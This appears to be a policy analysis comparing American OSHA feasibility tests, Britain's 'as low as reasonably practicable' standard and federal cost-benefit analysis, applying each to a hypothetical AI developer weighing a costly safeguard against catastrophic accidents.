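In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (August 1980), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an OSHA limit on airborne lead that affected at least 800,000 workers in more than 40 industries. The court held that a limit is economically feasible unless it would "threaten massive dislocation to, or imperil the existence of, the industry". A heavy financial burden alone does not make a limit infeasible. OSHA has to estimate compliance costs reasonably and show a reasonable likelihood that they will not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, "even if it does portend disaster for some marginal firms".

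The court upheld most of the lead rule but sent it back for OSHA to reconsider whether several industries could meet it. The D.C. Circuit (1991) was still hearing objections from six of them more than ten years later. OSHA had also given industries between one and ten years to comply, depending on their technical and economic capacity. So an industry that claimed it could not afford the rule could get more time or have the evidence reconsidered, while the 50-microgram limit stayed the same.

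Judging the industry instead of the firm makes some sense, because competitors bound by the same rule can all raise prices together. A Senate committee wrote in 1970 that many employers could not invest in safety and stay competitive unless the law compelled their rivals to do the same. This argument is weaker when the rule doesn't bind foreign rivals. The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling* reported the cotton industry's warning that OSHA's rule would price American textiles out of the world market. The Research Triangle Institute, which OSHA had hired to study the costs, expected little effect, partly because trade agreements restricted imports. AI developers may have no such protection from foreign competitors that a safety rule doesn't cover.

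In the cotton dust case, OSHA had found that the industry would keep its "long-term profitability and competitiveness", so the Supreme Court did not decide whether a limit that destroyed those could still be feasible.

### The revenue and profit screen

OSHA uses a quick test to identify industries that a rule might endanger. It estimates the yearly cost of compliance and divides it by the industry's yearly revenue and by its yearly profit. It generally treats a rule as economically feasible if the cost is below 1% of revenue or 10% of profit.

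Equipment lasts for years, so analysts first convert its price into a yearly cost. Suppose a foundry has $20 million in revenue and $1 million in profit, and needs $400,000 of ventilation that will last ten years. Paid off over those ten years at 7% interest, the ventilation costs about $57,000 a year. Running it and testing the air cost another $23,000 a year. The total of $80,000 is 0.4% of revenue and 8% of profit, so the foundry is below both thresholds.

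A firm that earns ten cents of profit on each dollar of revenue reaches both thresholds at the same cost. The foundry earns five cents, so it reaches the profit threshold first, at $100,000 a year, and the revenue threshold at $200,000. A firm that earns more than ten cents reaches the revenue threshold first.

If the cost exceeds a threshold, OSHA has to look further, but it does not have to drop or weaken the rule. It calls the thresholds "fairly modest". The cotton study, which predates the screen in the silica rule, shows what a fuller inquiry can involve. The Research Triangle Institute assumed a stricter rule costing $2.7 billion, about four times OSHA's estimate of $656.5 million for the final rule. If yarn makers could not raise prices at all, one of six types of operation would have a negative return on investment, and the others would earn between 1.4% and 3.9%, compared with an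 average of 4.1% before. If they raised prices enough to keep their old returns, sales of cotton yarn would fall by about 1.7%. The institute also found that smaller firms would have the most trouble borrowing the money, but concluded that the industry as a whole was not in serious danger.

### The silica rule

Silica dust comes from cutting or crushing rock, concrete and brick, and it scars the lungs. In 2016 OSHA lowered the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. It estimated that 85 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit of 100 for 45 years would die of lung diseases other than cancer, and that the new limit would reduce this to 44. Both figures are far above 1 in 1,000. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths and 918 cases of illness a year.

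Industry groups challenged the rule's economic feasibility in three industries. The table shows OSHA's cost estimate for each as a share of profit, and how much that estimate could have risen before it reached 10%. The figures for foundries and construction are for the worst-affected subgroup.

| Industry | Cost as a share of profit | Rise in cost needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic fracturing | 7.94% | 26% |
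| Foundries | 5.62% | 78% |
| Construction | 3.66% | 173% |

Costs in hydraulic fracturing were also 0.56% of revenue. But costs for small and very small fracturing firms, and for very small foundries, exceeded the thresholds. OSHA studied these firms further and concluded that the rule would not cause massive dislocation. The D.C. Circuit upheld that conclusion in 2017 because the test allows some firms to fail.

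### What evidence a firm must bring

OSHA has to prove the significant risk and support its cost estimate with substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. A company or trade association that challenges the rule in court must show that OSHA's evidence falls short of this standard, and offering a different estimate is not enough. The foundries produced a consultants' study with much higher costs, but the judges declined to choose between the two estimates because that was OSHA's job.

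Some of the industry's evidence was also weak. Its estimate for cleaning foundries relied on a single price quote and on conversations with industry representatives. In the cotton case, an equipment executive who had estimated the industry's costs refused to reveal his sources and told the hearing, "You can only take my word for the figures." OSHA adopted his estimate as the most up to date, although the estimate assumed looser limits for some operations. The Supreme Court thought this reasonable because OSHA could not obtain the detailed data it needed for a better figure. The industry later provided survey data, with details removed to hide the identity of individual mills, but OSHA said the data was too incomplete to use. A firm whose cost argument depends on confidential data may have to disclose that data to make a persuasive case.

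A challenger also needs to find a large error. OSHA assumed that half the cost of controls in foundries with high dust levels came from meeting the old limit, so it did not count that half towards the new one. The judges said any error in this assumption would be harmless because the estimated costs were so far below the thresholds. To win, a firm would need figures for the typical company in its industry, submitted while OSHA was still writing the rule, that pushed the cost well past the thresholds. It would then have to explain why companies could not raise prices or borrow. The test favours the regulator, so the 2017 decision establishes only that OSHA's estimates were reasonable. Judging their accuracy would require data on what firms later paid.

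A single employer has little room to argue that it cannot afford to comply with an OSHA limit. Congress allowed temporary exemptions when a firm could not get the staff, equipment or building work in time, but it ruled out economic hardship as a reason. It offered small businesses loans instead. If an employer shows that ventilation or other controls cannot bring a particular job within the cotton dust or silica limit, it must still reduce the dust as far as feasible and give workers respirators.

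### The invented developer under the feasibility test

The $200 million safeguard would cost the hypothetical AI developer 0.5% of its revenue and 5% of its profit, half the threshold in each case. If the rest of the industry is in a similar position, the regulator would require the safeguard in both version A (10,000 deaths), where it failed cost-benefit analysis, and version B (a million deaths).

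First, though, the regulator would have to find a significant risk, and OSHA's method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. OSHA estimates one worker's risk over a 45-year career. If the accident could kill anyone among the world's eight billion people, 45 years without the safeguard would give each person about a 1 in 18 million chance of dying in version A, and 1 in 180,000 in version B. Both lie between 1 in 1,000, which clearly counts as significant, and 1 in a billion, which probably does not. A developer might therefore win before the regulator examined its finances. A regulator could avoid this by judging significance from the total number of expected deaths, but that would depart from OSHA's practice.

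If the regulator finds the risk significant, the test not only approves the safeguard but requires the strictest feasible level of protection. The developer could spend another $200 million before reaching either threshold. If that money cut the yearly chance of an accident only from 5 in 10,000 to 4.9 in 10,000, it would prevent a tenth of an expected death a year in version A, at $2 billion for each death avoided. Courts have set a weak limit on such demands. Unions that ask judges to order stricter protection than OSHA chose must show that it would bring more than a trivial benefit. The regulator and the courts would have to argue about whether a tenth of a death is trivial.

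### Spending a lot to save few lives

The main criticism of the test is that it can force an industry to spend heavily for a small gain in safety. Brick makers complained that OSHA's silica rule imposed very large costs on them and brought no measurable health benefit. The judges answered that OSHA had found a significant risk in the brick industry and that the brick makers had not otherwise claimed they couldn't afford the rule. Under this test, that was enough to reject the complaint, even if the brick makers were right about the size of the benefit.

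The silica rule as a whole is a poor example of waste. *Final OSHA Silica Standards* (2016), from the American Action Forum, a think tank, put its cost at about $1.06 billion a year. The GAO reported OSHA's central estimate of the benefits as $4.8 billion or $8.7 billion, depending on how heavily future benefits are discounted, which matters because silica diseases take many years to develop. Dividing the cost by the 642 deaths avoided gives about $1.7 million per death, ignoring the illnesses. At that rate, $150 million would avoid about 90 deaths, whereas the last step of the AI safeguard costs that much and avoids one death in version A.

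The textile industry made this argument in general terms, warning of a serious misallocation of the limited resources for worker safety. Brennan replied in a footnote that the argument was better suited to deciding which hazards OSHA should tackle first. His main reply was that Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits, by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. Congress knew the rules would be expensive. Senator Ralph Yarborough told his colleagues that the costs would go into the price of consumer goods, and that the country should pay them for the sake of its 80 million workers.

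This is a persuasive reading of the law, but it doesn't show that the balance was a good one. A better defence is that relaxing a rule does not move the money to a better use. If the AI developer avoids spending $150 million, it keeps the money, and silica workers are no safer. The criticism is stronger when a rule uses scarce resources already devoted to safety. A rule could reduce protection overall if it made a developer's limited number of safety researchers spend a year on a tiny improvement to one safeguard while a larger danger went unaddressed.

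The feasibility test has a practical advantage for AI. A regulator needs some evidence of danger but doesn't have to defend a precise probability of catastrophe, and the financial accounts it needs already exist.

### Where the test strains

The construction industry has thousands of firms and can survive losing its weakest. Suppose instead that an industry has four AI developers, three like the invented one and a smaller one with $5 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit. If each has to spend $200 million, the total is 0.64% of the group's revenue and about 6.6% of its profit, so the industry passes. The smaller firm, however, would lose its entire profit. Workplace law would normally accept a marginal firm's loss, but here it might remove a quarter of the competitors, and the lead decision also protects an industry's competitive structure. Exempting the smaller firm could be worse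 if its models are as dangerous as the others'. The regulator could give it more time or help with the cost, as Congress did for small businesses in 1970.

The ratio of cost to profit is meaningless when a company makes a loss, as young companies often do. If the invented developer lost $4 billion instead of earning it, the safeguard would cost minus 5% of profit, which is technically below the 10% threshold. Anthropic's reported loss for the first half of 2026 would create the same problem. A regulator could rely on revenue alone, but 1% of revenue may be trivial for a company with plenty of cash and bankrupt one that is about to run out. The regulator would have to ask how long the company could keep raising money, which depends as much on investors' moods as on the safeguard.

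Profits also change over time. The fracturing industry complained that OSHA had used revenue and profit figures from before a fall in oil prices that bankrupted several companies. The rule's cost was 7.94% of profit, so a drop in profit of about a fifth would have taken it past the threshold. OSHA used newer data, cited a forecast that prices would recover, and noted that the rule cost the industry a small fraction of what ordinary swings in energy prices did. The judges agreed that the industry's troubles did not come from the rule.

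An AI developer can cause such a swing itself. If the invented company spent an extra $3 billion on research computing this year, its profit would fall to $1 billion and the cost of the same safeguard would rise from 5% of profit to 20%. The company would be just as able to afford the safeguard, because it chose the extra spending. A regulator could reduce the problem by averaging several years' profits and adding back spending the company could have postponed.

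## Britain's test: is the cost grossly disproportionate to the risk?

British regulators avoid these accounting problems by ignoring a company's profit. Their test of gross disproportion comes from a dispute about a coal mine.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith described the owner weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in "money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate and the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

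Asquith also made the owner prove the disproportion. American law puts the burden of proof on the regulator. The nuclear regulator must justify any measure above its floor, and OSHA must show that an industry can bear the cost of a limit. When the evidence about a risk is poor, as it is for AI, who has the burden of proof can decide the case.

Parliament built the idea into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed that judges applying the Act weigh the likelihood of the harm against the means of preventing it, including their cost. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the Act's wording and "as low as reasonably practicable"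 (ALARP) as the same test.

The word "gross" has a weaker legal basis than its long use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety trade press, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on the test, so it has written most of the detail itself, and a court could still disagree with it.

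### Three bands of risk

HSE's main account of how it makes decisions began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and base them on public opinion. HSE later extended the approach to other industries.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. HSE rules out an activity in the top, unacceptable band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the middle, tolerable band, people accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, but the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom, broadly acceptable band, HSE does not usually ask for further risk reduction, though the legal duty still applies. A cost argument therefore matters mainly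 in the middle band, and the top band works much like a safety floor.

HSE's guideline for the top of the middle band is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The bottom is 1 in a million for both. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), so even these dangerous industries were well inside the middle band.

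These limits protect individuals and may not account for accidents that kill many people at once. For major industrial sites, HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It derived this threshold from the risk that ministers had judged barely tolerable at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames.

The two criteria lead to opposite conclusions about the invented AI developer, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. If the risk falls evenly on eight billion people, each person's yearly chance of death is about 1 in 800 million in version A (10,000 deaths) and 1 in 8 million in version B (a million deaths). Both are in the broadly acceptable band.

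HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical sites. It extended the Canvey Island criterion to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. On that assumption, an accident killing 10,000 people is tolerable only below 1 in a million a year, and one killing a million only below 1 in 100 million. The developer's risk is a thousand times too high in version A and a hundred thousand times too high in version B. The safeguard only halves it, so the risk would still be unacceptable.

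HSE warned that the Canvey Island criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, and nobody designed it for AI. Still, a regulator that borrowed the British framework would have to choose between the two starting points. If it counted only the risk to each individual, the developer would have little left to do, but if it counted the whole accident, cost would hardly be considered. The rest of the example assumes that the regulator places the risk in the middle band.

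### Good practice comes before the arithmetic

Most British employers never calculate whether a measure is worth its cost. HSE expects them to follow relevant good practice, which it finds in approved codes, government guidance, technical standards and guidance agreed by trade or professional bodies. The people who agreed the practice have already considered its cost, so if it requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one however briefly anyone uses it.

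HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* bars a company from using its own cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice unless the company shows "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. The analysis also can't justify an intolerable risk or be the only reason for leaving out a measure.

HSE also warns that something is not necessarily good practice just because every firm in an industry does it. Otherwise, firms could lower their legal duty by all neglecting the same precaution.

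### Why a firm's finances don't matter

HSE states that an individual firm's ability to afford a measure is "not a legitimate factor", and neither is the financial viability of a particular project, because HSE must treat competitors equally. If poorer firms could spend less on protection, they could undercut firms that paid for it, and their workers would face a larger risk only because of their employer's finances. HSE therefore considers whether a measure is worth its cost, with a bias towards safety, but not whether the firm can afford it.

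This solves the problem of the developer that makes a loss, or lowers its profit by spending more on research. The smaller developer with $200 million in profit isn't excused either, even though the safeguard would take all of it. A developer's size could matter indirectly, because a less widely used model might cause a smaller accident, and the same safeguard would then bring less benefit.

HSE examines the cost figure closely. A company may count buying, installing, running and maintaining the equipment, training staff, and any lasting loss of output. It must subtract the savings the measure brings, and it may not inflate the cost by pricing a luxury version. If it counts the cost of a shutdown, it should show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the conclusion.

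The most important rule for AI covers measures that postpone production without reducing it. For these, HSE's checklist lets a company count as a cost little more than the interest on the postponed income. Its example is oil that stays in the field while engineers work on the platform. Suppose that $120 million of the invented safeguard's $200 million cost is income postponed for a month by extra testing. Interest at 5% a year would be only $0.5 million, so the cost would fall to $80.5 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit in version A would drop from about 3 to 1.2. An AI developer could reply that models, unlike oil, go out of date, so some of the income is lost for good, but it would have to show how much.

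### How much disproportion is gross

The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to safety benefit above which HSE considers a cost grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, a company has to spend up to £3 million to obtain £1 million of safety benefit. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. It reports that its nuclear inspectors started from rules of thumb given in evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which were factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Under the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, the factor rose from 1 to a suggested maximum of 10 as the risk approached the intolerable limit, but HSE had not settled how steeply it should rise.

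HSE's checklist uses the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, the expected harm is valued at about £9,300, including £6,684 for the deaths, at the 2003 value of £1,336,800 a life. HSE multiplies this by 10, the largest factor usually applied, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. That is a small sum for an accident of this size, because even that factor requires little spending when the estimated probability is low enough. An error in the probability would matter more than the choice of factor.

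HSE accounts for such errors by resolving doubt against the company. When the inputs to these calculations are uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, HSE is not convinced by a refusal to adopt a measure if the cost exceeds the chosen limit by less than that factor, unless the company has already used the extreme values. HSE also lets companies discount future costs faster than future safety benefits, at 3.5% a year against 1.5%. A benefit worth £1 million in 25 years counts as about £690,000 today at 1.5%, but only £420,000 at 3.5%.

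HSE also justifies a high factor on the grounds that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. Its own specialists were less sure. In guidance that has since been withdrawn, they noted that research had questioned building this aversion into the mathematics, and they preferred to judge sites by their expected number of deaths. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI, because the harm in the invented case comes almost entirely from one very large accident.

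### The invented safeguard under the British test

The table shows the ratio of cost to benefit for both safeguards. The last column uses a value of $3 million per life, a rounded conversion of HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65 million at that year's exchange rate. Britain's value rises with national income, so a current figure would be higher.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected deaths avoided a year | Ratio at $13 million a life | Ratio at $3 million a life |
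|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter, version A | $50 million | 4 | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| Full, version A | $200 million | 5 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| Lighter, version B | $50 million | 400 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Full, version B | $200 million | 500 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In version B, the developer must install the full safeguard at any factor and either value of life. In version A, at $13 million a life, a factor of 10 would require it to spend up to $650 million for this benefit, so it must install the full safeguard. A factor of 3 sets the limit at $195 million, which is $5 million less than the full safeguard costs, so the developer could refuse it but would still have to install the lighter one. But if its figures could be off by a factor of 3, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 3.1 would not be a convincing reason to refuse. The ratio would have to be above 9.

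The lower British value of a life changes the result in version A. At $3 million a life, the full safeguard costs more than 13 times its benefit, so even a factor of 10 does not require it, and the lighter safeguard becomes the disputed case. The break-even value is $4 million a life, above which a factor of 10 still requires the full safeguard. Doubling the value of a life has the same effect as doubling the factor, so a disagreement about the factor can really be a disagreement about the value of a life.

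HSE also has an unusual rule for choosing between options. It compares each one with the present situation and requires the safest whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, even if another is much cheaper and only slightly less safe. In version A, with a factor of 10 and $13 million a life, the developer must therefore buy the full safeguard for $200 million. The last step alone costs $150 million and prevents $13 million of harm. That ratio of 11.5 exceeds the factor of 10, but HSE's method does not test the last step separately.

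A developer could install the lighter safeguard first, so that it became the present situation, and then refuse the last step because 11.5 is more than 10. HSE partly addresses this with its principle that companies must look at risks as a whole and not "in a slice of time". A regulator applying the test to AI would need to enforce that principle, or a company's legal duty would depend on the order in which it bought its safeguards.

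### What the calculation leaves out

The public's reaction to an accident can be far larger than the accident's expected cost. HSE (2025) gives the example of the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, which killed about 30 people, led to a public inquiry, damaged confidence in the railway industry and its regulator, and greatly affected HSE's own costs and staffing. But a company weighing a particular measure counts only the risk of many deaths at once, and HSE accounts for public anger and lost trust when it writes the rules.

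It did this after four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993. The risk of death in adventure activities had been low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. Respondents to the public consultation still supported licensing, and the rules took effect in 1996. Companies could not avoid the rules by arguing that the risk was low, because society had decided to expect more care from people who take children canoeing.

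ORR, the rail regulator, does not let a company reject a precaution by quoting its cost across the whole network. If the cost of fixing one piece of equipment is proportionate to the harm it could cause, the company must fix it, even if it owns many others like it. HSE adds that a measure too expensive to adopt everywhere may still be reasonably practicable at the most dangerous places. By the same reasoning, if one product carried most of the danger, an AI developer with hundreds of products could not refuse to monitor that one by citing the cost of monitoring them all.

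### The charge that the test wastes money

British nuclear companies say the test in practice produces endless small improvements at great expense. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government had set up to review nuclear rules, reported in August that many stakeholders wanted ALARP re-evaluated. They said the way people interpreted "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and added cost and time.

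The taskforce's final report in November, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), went further. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. John Fingleton, the economist who led the taskforce, said regulators frequently made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, partly because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. He wanted the government, not individual regulators, to set the national standard for tolerable risk. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, highlighted his proposal that ministers issue statutory directions to the nuclear and environmental regulators on how to interpret ALARP.

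The charge is plausible but hard to check, because Fingleton did not cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind the case studies in the report's main text, partly to let people speak openly. He also praised the industry's safety record, said he did not intend to weaken safety, and acknowledged that regulation was only one cause of delay and expense.

Another of his findings suggests a different cause. Much of the industry, he says, is close to a monopoly and has little financial incentive to cut costs or challenge disproportionate decisions. The British test relies on the company to object, because the company has to prove gross disproportion. An operator that can pass the cost to customers or taxpayers may not object, even when the cost is grossly disproportionate. AI developers have many competitors, so they would be more likely to object too often.

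The government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. The Prime Minister also pledged in December 2025 to extend the approach to other infrastructure, according to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025). In a law firm's commentary, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) noted that one recommendation had important consequences for safety law well beyond nuclear power.

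The UK government's detailed plan, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), followed in March. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers would know what it meant. They also promised to consult by the summer, keep the existing level of protection, and finish any changes by the end of the year. An expert panel was to define the three risk bands more clearly for the nuclear sector by June. The government also planned to let the nuclear regulator consider national security, climate and economic growth. That would address a gap in HSE's method, which counts only costs to the company and not what the public loses when a useful project is late.

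Its main example of excess was the regulator's public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts a year from a nuclear site, less than 1% of the 2.6 that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. The government said this target led regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit. But it kept the linear model, under which every dose, however small, carries some risk. At the 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer per rem used earlier, 0.02 millisieverts gives a person a 1 in a million chance, which is HSE's line between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk. The target therefore follows from the model and the framework that the government kept.

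The existing test can already deal with the cost of upgrades below that line. If 10,000 neighbours each receive 0.02 millisieverts a year and an upgrade would remove all of it, the benefit is 20 person-rem a year, or $130,000 at the earlier price of $6,500 per person-rem. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the plant would not have to spend more than $1.3 million a year. If inspectors demand $10 million, they are misapplying the test, and better guidance would correct that without a new definition.

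A definition of "grossly disproportionate" could still help companies that cannot predict what inspectors will accept. Its effect would depend on whether it set a number. In version A, a legal factor of 2 would let the developer refuse the full safeguard, while a factor of 10 would require it. The best defence of leaving the factor open is HSE's argument that a generous margin compensates for imprecise estimates, which are least precise for rare and terrible accidents.

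### Borrowing the test for AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that frontier developers should use the methods of established safety engineering, including ALARP and the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a company could accept the remaining risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate.

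ALARP cannot do this alone. If the severity really is infinite, any cut in the probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The company would have to buy every safeguard that reduced the probability at all. The test can limit spending only if someone gives extinction a finite value. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, at $13 million each, a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion would avoid 8 expected deaths, worth $104 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to about $1 billion a year on it. How to price such a catastrophe is contested.

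HSE criticises purely financial comparisons because they set no upper limit on risk, and it believes society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". On that view, a regulator could put extinction in this category and refuse to weigh it against money. It would then need to say what probability, if any, is low enough to ignore, because banning every conceivable chance of catastrophe would forbid nearly everything.

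Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, are more cautious about such calculations. They list ALARP as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but concentrate on fixed limits to the likelihood and severity of harm. They would use these limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities call for extra safeguards, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They see the weight given to the cost of safeguards as a value judgement, and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits.

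Their objection to relying on estimates applies at least as strongly to the British test, which needs two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without. HSE's treatment of uncertainty would at least stop developers from benefiting from it. If a developer's accident estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 and the disproportion factor were 3, the developer could convincingly refuse a safeguard only if it cost 300 times its estimated benefit. Few safeguards would cost that much, so companies might end up adopting almost everything available. HSE rejects that outcome in other industries, giving the example of furniture makers having to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

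AI regulators also cannot rely on good practice as HSE does, at least for now. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. A body of developers could write standards, and a regulator could adopt the parts it found strong enough.

The result of the test would also depend on when the cost is judged. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, because aircraft safety comes from decisions that engineers make throughout development. HSE accepts that a measure may be reasonably practicable in a new plant but not in an old one, where it costs more to fit. A developer that left safety until the end of training could use the same reasoning to argue that a safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate, even though the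 developer's own delay had raised that cost. The regulator could prevent this by using what the safeguard would have cost when the developer planned the model.

The test works much better for narrow systems with measurable errors. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), co-written by HSE staff, applies it to a program that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. On 246 test images, the program passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. The paper compares the expected cost of three methods: a human inspector at £350 an image, the program alone, and a combination in which the inspector checks only images the program flags for the more dangerous faults. If all the faults were porosity, the combination had the lowest expected cost once more than 82.4% of the welds were sound.

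Di Francesco and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the inspector never makes a mistake. They also chose the method with the lowest expected cost, without giving safety the extra weight that gross disproportion requires. But they knew the true condition of every weld, so they could count the program's errors. A developer estimating how often its model might help cause a mass killing has no comparable set of known answers.

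## Comparing the cost with the value of the harm avoided

British regulators can require a company to spend more on safety than the avoided harm is worth. American regulators more often compare the two sums as they stand and want the benefit to justify the cost. Presidents of both parties have required this comparison for big federal rules, so an agency would probably have to make it before imposing a safeguard on AI developers. Courts weigh cost against harm in a similar way when they decide whether a firm was negligent, and so do officials who enforce consumer-protection law.

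### Which rules need an analysis, and who checks it

President Ronald Reagan introduced the requirement in 1981 through an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, according to Great Lakes Now. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces the present version to President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which has required agencies since 1993 to assess the costs, benefits and other effects of their major rules. The full analysis applies to rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, according to PolicyRisk. A rule that made the invented developer install its $200 million safeguard would need the full analysis even if it applied to no other company.

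The agency sends its draft and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has a staff of roughly 50 within the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA gathers objections from the rest of the government and works with the agency on changes. The agency then publishes the proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

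OMB can return a rule to the agency if the analysis is poor, but its review office, OIRA, has sent back fewer than 1% of rules. Agencies have withdrawn about 6% during review. Returns were more common in 2001, when OIRA's new head, John Graham, sent back 14 rules with public letters explaining what was wrong with them. OMB also requires a formal probability analysis for rules with an effect above $1 billion.

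### Discounting, and the official price of a life

OMB's instructions to agencies, Circular A-4, were first issued in 2003. That version tells agencies to discount future costs and benefits at two rates, 3% and 7%. The American Action Forum explains that the 3% rate represents the value people put on having something sooner, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private investment.

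The Biden administration replaced Circular A-4 in November 2023 and lowered the central discount rate to 2%, according to a journal article also called *Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a return to the old version, and OMB reinstated it in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, OMB also returned to its 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes through *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). In *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, EDGI objects that the law requires peer review of such guidance, and that nobody had called for any nearly ten months after Trump's order.

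The discount rate makes no difference to the invented safeguard, because each year's cost buys that year's protection, but it matters a great deal for research whose benefits come later. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion today on research that will avoid 150 expected deaths in 20 years, worth $1.95 billion at $13 million each. That benefit is worth $1.3 billion today at 2% a year and $1.1 billion at 3%, so the research passes at both rates. At 7% it is worth only $500 million, and the research fails. A requirement to fund long-term safety research could therefore pass at one of OMB's two rates and fail at the other, which would leave the decision to the agency's judgement.

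Agencies set their own values of a statistical life, but the values are similar. In 2021 the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, the EPA about $12.2 million and the Department of Health and Human Services about $12.1 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate these values mainly from how much more employers pay for riskier work. The Department of Transportation gives a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty.

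Even at the top of that range, the full safeguard costs more than the harm it avoids in version A, where the accident kills 10,000 people. It costs $200 million, and the five expected deaths it avoids a year are worth between $35 million and $83 million. The lighter safeguard costs $50 million and avoids four expected deaths, which are worth less than its cost at the bottom of the range and more at the top.

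### When an agency must count the cost

A president can require this analysis, but Congress decides whether an agency may use it to set the rule. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality limits under the Clean Air Act. Another part of the Act tells the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Court held that it had to take cost into account. An AI law that told a regulator to do what was "appropriate" would probably let developers object to a rule's cost, while one that told it to protect public health might not.

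The Court did not decide how the EPA should weigh the cost, or which benefits it should count. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) describes how the EPA's answer has changed since. Equipment that removes mercury from a power plant's smoke also removes other pollutants, and these ancillary benefits can be larger than the intended ones. In 2020 the EPA compared the cost mainly with the benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants the rule targets, and found regulation not worthwhile. In 2023 and 2024 it counted the broader health benefits, reversed that finding and tightened the limits. In February 2026 it repealed the tighter limits and argued that the benefits of cutting other pollutants should not determine the result.

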